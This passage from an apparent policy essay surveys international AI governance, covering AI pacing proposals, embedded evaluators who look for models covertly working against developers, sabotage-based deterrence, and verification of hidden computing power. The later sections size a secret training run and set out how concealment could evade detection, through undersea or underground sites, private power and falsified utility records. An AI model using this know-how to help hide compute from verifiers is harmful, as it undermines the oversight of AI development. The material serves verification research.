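The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, is the one that would need remote supervision. Amodei offers the Cold War Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a model for it. The newspaper's columnist objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, but nobody can count a rate of self-improvement. From outside, a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on the resources used for development.

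At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed something easier to measure, a law for American companies with five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises. Companies would have to assess risks before they trained or internally deployed an advanced model. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies. After finishing a powerful new model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a more advanced one. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

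A waiting period is simpler to check than a rate, because an evaluator inside the company can see when training finished and when researchers started to use the model. A foreign government would still have trouble checking one. It might detect that a data centre was busy during the 60-day wait, but it would also need to know whether the new model was writing code for its successor or for a customer such as a bank.

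Anthropic has started to follow a weaker version of the rule. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, it will wait 14 days after training a new model before using the results to improve later ones. It has also put off the main training of its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, while it improves its security. These delays are a real disadvantage for a company in a close race, but they're short compared with a ten-year delay, and Anthropic can drop them whenever it likes.

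#### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

Amodei wants the United States to slow down while keeping its lead by denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The New Indian Express columnist thinks these aims conflict. Amodei fears what the Leuven preprint calls "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the preprint, this danger ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing would do more for an agreement than export controls. Controls might still deter a sprint by making it less likely to succeed, and they would give the United States more time to be careful if no agreement were reached.

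Amodei also uses China to argue against stopping altogether. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that this is an objection to the United States pausing alone and has little bearing on a pause that China joined. Thezvi would like Amodei to state whether he would support a joint pause, and suspects that he wouldn't, because of the benefits he expects from AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. If so, Amodei and MIRI disagree mainly about whether anyone knows how to build AI safely, and better verification won't settle that.

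### What became of the evaluator pledges

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that evaluators should have employee-like access and said his company would do the same, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. He added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be a much weaker commitment, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

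Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

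Excluding architecture details would matter a good deal under an international agreement, because a verifier checking a FLOP limit would need them or some other way to measure the training run. The size of a run depends partly on how many weights the model has and how it uses them, so an evaluator without those details may have to take the company's word for the FLOP count. METR can probably do without them because it is mainly looking for dangerous behaviour.

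OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will make two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but judges that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

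Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported other gaps. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

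So after about two months, outsiders could see much more than before, though still far less than an employee could. The companies are also choosing their own evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years, and that METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The article adds that heavy regulation would protect large companies from new competitors. A rival government would have ample excuse to disbelieve METR's findings, though none of this shows that they are wrong.

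Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues in reply that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. The payoff example supports this objection. Evaluators make a company that breaks its promises more likely to be caught, but if it then loses only some reputation, it can still gain by cheating, even when discovery is likely. Amodei's November proposal partly meets the objection by giving government the power to block a model, but Congress would have to pass it and the president would have to sign it.

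### Preparing for a slowdown that may not be needed

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress aren't convinced that the world should slow down. They find good evidence that AI research is moving quickly towards full automation, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress in AI's capabilities or whether it will bring severe risks. They still want governments to prepare, partly because the risks could be serious and partly because a frightened public might demand a cruder response, such as a general ban on new data centres.

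If pacing does become necessary, governments would, under this proposal, set thresholds at which automated research is likely to be dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making further automation safer or getting existing AI into wider use. Plan A slows everyone from the start, so this approach would delay development much less if the danger never came. It would also leave less room for error, since someone would have to notice that a company had reached a threshold before it went well past it.

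Their 23 recommendations are meant to be worth adopting either way. Each should target only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides if the risks turn out to be small. Nor should any of them put cautious laboratories or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. One group of measures would speed up work on verification technology, so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements later. Another would extend the American lead over China, to gain time and strengthen the American position in negotiations.

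The most developed measures concern disclosure. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how far AI has automated their research, what risks they have found and how they manage them. They would legally require companies to disclose information about risk management and incidents, but leave disclosure of the underlying science voluntary. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike Plan A, which calls for total transparency, Fist and colleagues think some breakthroughs should stay secret if foreign companies don't know about them.

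The case for preparing is easier to accept than the case for pacing, because verification takes years to develop. If governments wait until they are sure they need it, they could end up in the situation shown in the first payoff table, where they want to slow down but can't check on each other. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm even then, and one of their main worries is that governments would regulate badly.

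## The case against an international supervisor

People oppose an international supervisor for four main reasons, which partly contradict one another. Some fear that the United States would lose its lead in AI. Some would rather have rival states restrain each other with threats. Others expect AI to spread no matter what governments do, and some fear the supervisor itself.

### The cost to the leader

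The American government rejects the idea. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a summit in India in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Axios (2025) reported a similar statement to a UN debate the previous September. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States was the only country to push back there, and Kratsios seemed sceptical even of voluntary compacts.

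In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios argues that people benefit from AI only if they adopt it, and that bureaucracy and central control would discourage adoption. He cites nuclear power as a warning because he believes the world abandoned it for decades out of fear. He also says that rules aimed at speculative risks protect established companies from competitors and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He wants each government to regulate particular uses of AI at home, and he offers other countries American chips and models, with financing to help buy them.

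This objection stems from a worry about competition. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. If he is right, a limit on the largest training runs does the most harm to the country best able to carry them out. If China then cheated, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing, which is the worst result in the earlier payoff example.

Good supervision is meant to prevent that, and Kratsios doesn't discuss whether it could. He objects partly on principle, describing joining international efforts as either symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination. Better detection would reassure someone who feared Chinese cheating, but it wouldn't answer this objection of principle.

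*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues in response that the rivalry is itself expensive. Washington already uses export controls to decide which American models companies may release and to whom, and Beijing is moving towards similar controls. Each country may soon ban the other's models. Airbnb, DoorDash and many American start-ups reportedly use Chinese models. These models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

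MacCarthy proposes that a neutral body set standards on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Approved auditors would test every model against those standards before release, and websites that host open models would have to check for a certificate. This would be much less intrusive than remote supervision of data centres, but it would not cover models that a company or an army kept for its own use.

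The smaller the American lead, the less the United States would give up by cooperating. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that Chinese advances make collaboration the rational American response. They wrote just after DeepSeek's r1 had matched recent American models. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* disputes that the competition has a finish line, and describes it as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. If so, a limit on frontier training would hurt the leader less than Kratsios's side fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

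### Deterrence instead of an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree that an unrestrained race would be dangerous, but they expect fear to restrain it. Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

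The argument is that a state that alone had superintelligence might develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate every other state, perhaps even overcoming their nuclear deterrents. Its rivals would know this and wouldn't trust a promise of peaceful use, so they would spy on its AI projects and disable any that looked likely to succeed. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try to gain sole control of superintelligence.

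The attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The proposal also asks governments to talk about their red lines and to put data centres in rural areas, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

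In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think such attacks would be feasible. Frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

#### Why nuclear deterrence is an imperfect model

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the difference from the Cold War in a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a government gains by striking first only if a successful strike is worth more than

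*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of the attempt. If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and *π* is 10%, victory would have to be worth 910. As *π* approaches zero, no prize is large enough, so each side can safely wait.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The loser of a race to build it would have no means left to retaliate, and would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI. Both sides therefore have a reason to act early.

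Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the attack comes before anyone has won, much as the United States has tried to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. That answers the objection about retaliation, but deterrence then depends on noticing a project in time and being able to stop it.

#### Whether rivals could see enough

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could track each other's AI progress. He argues that counts of chips and data centres are poor guides to it, because a better algorithm can matter as much. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts, at many laboratories and sites. Chinese firms are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, so the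 two countries don't have an equal view of each other's work. A spy who can judge a rival's progress can probably also steal its methods.

Either a missed threat or a false alarm could be disastrous. A government might lose everything if it failed to detect a breakthrough, or start a war if it thought that chips bought for a national cloud service were meant for building superintelligence.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a country has 100 large AI projects and one of them is secretly automating its research. A rival's analysts have a 90% chance of flagging that project and a 10% chance of flagging each of the others. They would raise about ten false alarms and at most one correct one. Under an agreement, inspectors could visit every flagged project. A government that relied on threats would have to decide which ones to attack, although Hendrycks and Khoja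 would have it start with milder measures.

#### Whether they could respond in proportion

David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft agreement, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would usually only delay a project. Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a cluster's chips, a training run planned for 100 days would take about 112 days on the remaining chips. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going.

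A short delay won't deter a government that believes world dominance is at stake. It would have to fear something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and those are more likely to lead to war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines, or how escalatory a strike on AI infrastructure would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be missiles.

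Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are dangers of racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Frightened states would attack each other's projects anyway, and agreed steps of escalation would at least make the attacks more predictable. They also don't think red lines have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Even a delay would be useful, because a state that had to protect its project would have less to spend on research.

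This is a good reply to someone who prefers an open race, but a weaker argument against a supervisor, because Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to develop into international verification. They think governments won't accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one. Abecassis finds this circular, because states need to see each other's projects before they can make credible threats, but MAIM relies on those threats to persuade rivals to let them look. He would draw the lines much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily.

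Some researchers associated with RAND want less reliance on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI elsewhere, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. That would reduce the temptation to attack first but do little about an AI that escaped everyone's control.

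### A technology that nobody can contain

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that superintelligence will soon determine everything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, but to take decades, because people have to build products and reorganise their work before a new capability makes much difference. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity.

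Critics of an international supervisor predict that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands will fail. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods. States can easily afford to train a leading model, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. As the cost falls, monitoring data centres becomes less practical, and a government that still wanted control would have to impose ever harsher restrictions. Such control would also make society more fragile. If thousands of services relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Windows.

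Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on resilience, which means limiting the harm when something goes wrong. For example, laboratories that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders, and hospitals and power companies could use AI to find their own security flaws. Governments could also require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

The pair also reject the argument that a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. There is no record of similar events or precise model to support such a number, and forecasters' estimates vary by orders of magnitude. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a global ban, but the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't make the risk small.

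#### The dispute over extraordinary measures

The writer Derek Thompson accepts that AI is changing the job market slowly, but he thinks its dangers are abnormal because new abilities can surprise even the developers, and that this justifies extraordinary rules to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They point out that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military action, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck for AI. Models with freely downloadable weights are at most a few months behind the most advanced models, so restrictions would delay the spread of new abilities by months at best.

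Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. When computer worms first appeared, attackers briefly had the advantage, and teenagers took down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has a poor record of investing in resilience.

Advocates of supervision reply that AI development does have a bottleneck, since most advanced AI chips come from one company. Stopping an existing capability from spreading is also different from stopping anyone from creating a new one. Rivals who match a frontier model within months show that it is hard to keep a capability exclusive, but not that someone could secretly train a model far larger than any that exists.

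The spread of AI becomes a bigger problem for a supervisor over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as in the trend Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. On 10,000 H100s at rated speed, the training time would fall from 19 months to 14 hours. A lasting ban would therefore need much more than a chip register, which is why MIRI would also restrict research.

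Resilience also carries risk. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models and more competition, but admit that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. They say governments should be ready to change course, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that they are probably closer to right about jobs, but argues that the larger question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

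Supervision and resilience can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and Baker and colleagues see a similar use for verification. The two groups disagree about how much time a supervisor could gain and how much it would restrict freedom.

### The danger of a powerful supervisor

A body that can watch and stop computation could use that power for other purposes. Kratsios warned in India that centralisation in the name of safety increases the danger of "tyrannical control". Kapoor and Narayanan predict that controls on AI would expand with each new capability, from the largest models to open models, then to publication and the movement of researchers. They expect the controls to spread next to other technologies, until governments have permanently gained power over what people can build, publish and study.

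Opponents of an international supervisor can cite some historical precedents. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised sharing any bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Everyone would be less secure today if those controls had remained.

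MIRI's draft supports the prediction, because its controls already extend from chips to the work of individual researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead leave control as close as possible to the people using AI, under several regulators that might compete.

Some supporters of supervision would spread power out. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes that an international organisation and every participating nation all hold significant capabilities, so that the organisation isn't the only one with power. That might protect countries from the supervisor and from each other, but it would do much less to protect citizens whose own government misused what it learned.

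A better reply is that someone will gain power over AI with or without an international supervisor. That could be a government that decides which models the public can use, or the handful of people whom Scher and colleagues fear. An international body could be less dangerous than either, but only if its rules limited what it could see and whom it could stop.

### Where the objections conflict

Deterrence depends on projects being too big to hide, while the argument from spread assumes that dangerous work will soon need much less equipment. Both assumptions could hold at different times. Large projects could be exposed to attack for some years before efficient algorithms let smaller ones do the same work. Arnold notes that Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help once development is less centralised. They would then be relying on verification when the work was harder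 to find.

The objections also conflict over how much a lead matters. If followers always catch up within months, the United States has little to lose by slowing down, and no state is likely to gain the monopoly that MAIM is meant to prevent. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubts that a lead would give a state a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

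Racing also conflicts with deterrence through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because a country trying to win should protect its laboratories as well as it can, while MAIM works only if they stay vulnerable to sabotage. Anyone who fears a supervisor's surveillance should also fear MAIM, which relies on spying without consent.

### What evidence would change minds

People who worry about losing the American lead in AI would have more reason to accept supervision if it could detect Chinese cheating early, or if the lead proved too short to be worth protecting. Those who reject any foreign authority on principle would still object.

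For supporters of deterrence, the main questions are whether a rival can recognise automated AI research from outside and how long that research would take to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If it took only days, threats would come too late, and governments would need earlier limits and a way to check that they were being followed. The case for relying on threats would be much stronger if sabotage could stop a project for years.

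In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called his framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. A frontier developer suddenly pulling years ahead of its followers would be strong evidence against his view, while small groups matching frontier models on modest hardware would support his doubts about policing data centres.

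Fear of a powerful supervisor depends more on how much it must monitor than on how dangerous AI is. A supervisor that could check a few thousand large sites without reading anyone's data would pose limited danger. But if it had to monitor small clusters, home computers and individual researchers, even people who accept MIRI's account of the risk from AI might reject it.

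## Whether undeclared computing power can be found

A supervisor can inspect only the data centres it knows about. Both a halt and a supervised pace therefore depend on finding undeclared ones, or on being fairly sure that there are none. The difficulty depends mostly on how small a forbidden project could be.

### How big a hidden project would be

Suppose a state wants to carry out a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit speed. Assume that the run achieves 40% of this, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The number of chips it needs is

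10²⁶ / (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000,

where 8.64 × 10⁶ is the number of seconds in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, these chips would draw about 41 megawatts (MW). A more patient state could take 400 days and manage with about 7,300 chips and 10 MW.

Better algorithms would also make the project smaller. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the trend Scher and colleagues cite, the same result will take a ninth of the computation two years later, and the 100-day run would need about 3,250 chips and 4.5 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the gain in chips' performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year, so a state that could also get chips two years newer would need less than 2 MW.

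Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to look for an undeclared project. Five, which they call national technical means (a term from arms control), need little or no access to the suspected country: satellite and aerial imagery, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three more are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which need the country's permission. The last two depend on special hardware that would let chips report their location or any forbidden use.

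### Accounting for every chip

A verifier could start with the number of AI chips ever made, subtract the destroyed chips and those it has located, and try to trace the rest. Few companies can make the chips or their essential parts. Only three, for example, produce the high-bandwidth memory that the best chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, so inspectors at the known factories could get a good count of the chips produced. Sales records, customs data and reports of large payments would then help them trace the chips to their buyers.

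Chip counts can reveal undeclared computing power only imprecisely. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, China held about 1.1 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners held 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with more work, perhaps a million would remain unexplained, and they use that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

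The accounts would have to be accurate to about 0.14% of the world total to rule out a hidden project of 29,000 chips, and to 0.016% to rule out one of 3,250. Public estimates are far less accurate than that. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its figures because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The error was about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, enough for 34 projects of 29,000 chips.

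A verifier with factory records and serial numbers would count chips much more accurately than researchers who work from company accounts. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The same percentage error therefore leaves more computing power unaccounted for each year, while better algorithms reduce the amount a cheat needs.

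#### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls are the most realistic test of chip accounting so far. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which has given smugglers good reason to hide their shipments. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers got 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power, and enough for more than twenty of the 29,000-chip projects at once.

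Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts these for false or exaggerated claims, then scales them up for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power has been detected, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each seems to handle. The methods give central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which are fairly close, but both depend on assumptions about trade that nobody has observed.

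The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips through a front company, and say that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), authorities in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

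Trade records also contain clues. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is hard to explain by rounding, but it doesn't show what was shipped or where it ended up. Searches for individual shipments find much less. The American nonprofit C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. It also searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips. Its analysts say these figures almost certainly understate the trade.

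Physical counts can reveal discrepancies that paperwork misses. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could supply the 29,000-chip project, although Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them are in China. A shortfall gives an inspector grounds to ask questions but doesn't prove a breach.

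Export controls are an imperfect guide to how an agreement would work. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can call them. A government that left some of its own chips off the register would create no such market. But an agreement would give verifiers factory records and inspection rights that American customs officers don't have in China.

Developers can also train models on chips in other countries. Fist and colleagues report the White House's claim that Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, was trained on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which its developer used over the internet. A perfect count of the chips in China would have missed that training run, so an agreement would need the cooperation of countries that rent out computing power.

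The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI computing power China could hide under Plan A without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. Its 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, assuming that China begins diverting chips a year before an agreement and does it competently. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's corrected count. After a year of algorithmic progress, the 100-day project would need just under 10,000 H100-equivalents, so even the lower figure would be enough.

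### Looking for the buildings

Analysts look for a data centre's cooling equipment in satellite images, since the chips aren't visible. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that 10,000 H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need large chillers or rows of cooling towers. Such equipment is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

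The equipment for 1,000 chips looks like what hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Similarly, an automated classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This is one small study, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. None of the results involved finding a site that someone was trying to hide.

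Epoch AI has the best public record of finding large data centres. It identifies candidates from news and earlier research, then confirms them with satellite images, permits and company documents. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, the sites it has found hold 15% of the world's frontier chips. More could be found, since Epoch AI looked only for the largest and most visible sites. Permits can reveal even plans to use restricted chips. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised by 3dtested, found that developers of 39 planned Chinese data centres had told local authorities they intended to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. These plans don't prove that anybody obtained the chips, and a state running a secret project wouldn't file such papers.

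Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from computing is hard to mask. They also warn that a state could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine an extreme version of releasing heat into water, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They conclude that infrared satellites would probably miss the heat except in calm, shallow water, and that listening for the machinery would work only slightly better.

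Building the cluster would be much harder to conceal than running it. The capsules would have to come from shipyards able to make large pressure vessels, and only 20 to 30 ships in the world may be able to lay the power cables. Repairs would also be a constant problem. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many common repairs require somebody to unplug or clean a part by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to build underground, or to disguise a site on land as an industrial plant. Those options are also difficult to detect. According to Scher and Thiergart, methods that reveal underground construction may not show whether it is a data centre.

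In the example, satellite images would have a good chance of revealing the 41 MW site if its owner did nothing to hide it. After two years of algorithmic progress, the 4.5 MW site would be in the range where Clymer's classifier failed.

### Following the electricity

A data centre running a large training job uses a great deal of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Anyone with an electricity company's records could look for customers with a high, steady load. Dividing the load by 1.4 kW gives a rough maximum for the number of H100s. Wasil and colleagues compare this method to economists' use of electricity consumption to check China's reported growth, and expect the method to catch only large violations unless the measurements improve.

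A search of this kind produces a list of candidate sites, which gets much longer when the search includes smaller projects. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites. They also cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A team of inspectors could visit every data centre above 10 MW within a few years, but probably not every one above 0.1 MW. Neither estimate includes other businesses with steady loads, such as refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 MW.

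Obtaining the records also requires the electricity companies' help, or spying on them. A state can order its companies to falsify records, or build a site with its own power supply. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, several times what the 41 MW project needs. A secret reactor would be expensive and would give intelligence agencies something else to find. A 4.5 MW project would need a far smaller generator.

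### People who know

Baker and colleagues treat satellites as a supplement, relying on them less than most writers do. Three of their six main layers of verification depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Governments could introduce these three soonest because they need little new technology.

What matters most for whistleblowing is how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A simple model illustrates this. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *q* of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

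*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Suppose that *q* is 0.5%. If 500 people know, the chance is 92% over a year but only about 50% over a 100-day training run. If 50 people know, it falls to 22% over a year and 7% over 100 days. The true chances could be far lower, because a government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. Construction workers, suppliers and neighbours might also notice something, especially at a large site.

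Financial rewards can persuade people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case against the bank Merrill Lynch in which three people shared $83 million. But those whistleblowers have courts to protect them. Someone who reports their own government to a foreign agency could be accused of treason, and may have no safe way to contact the agency.

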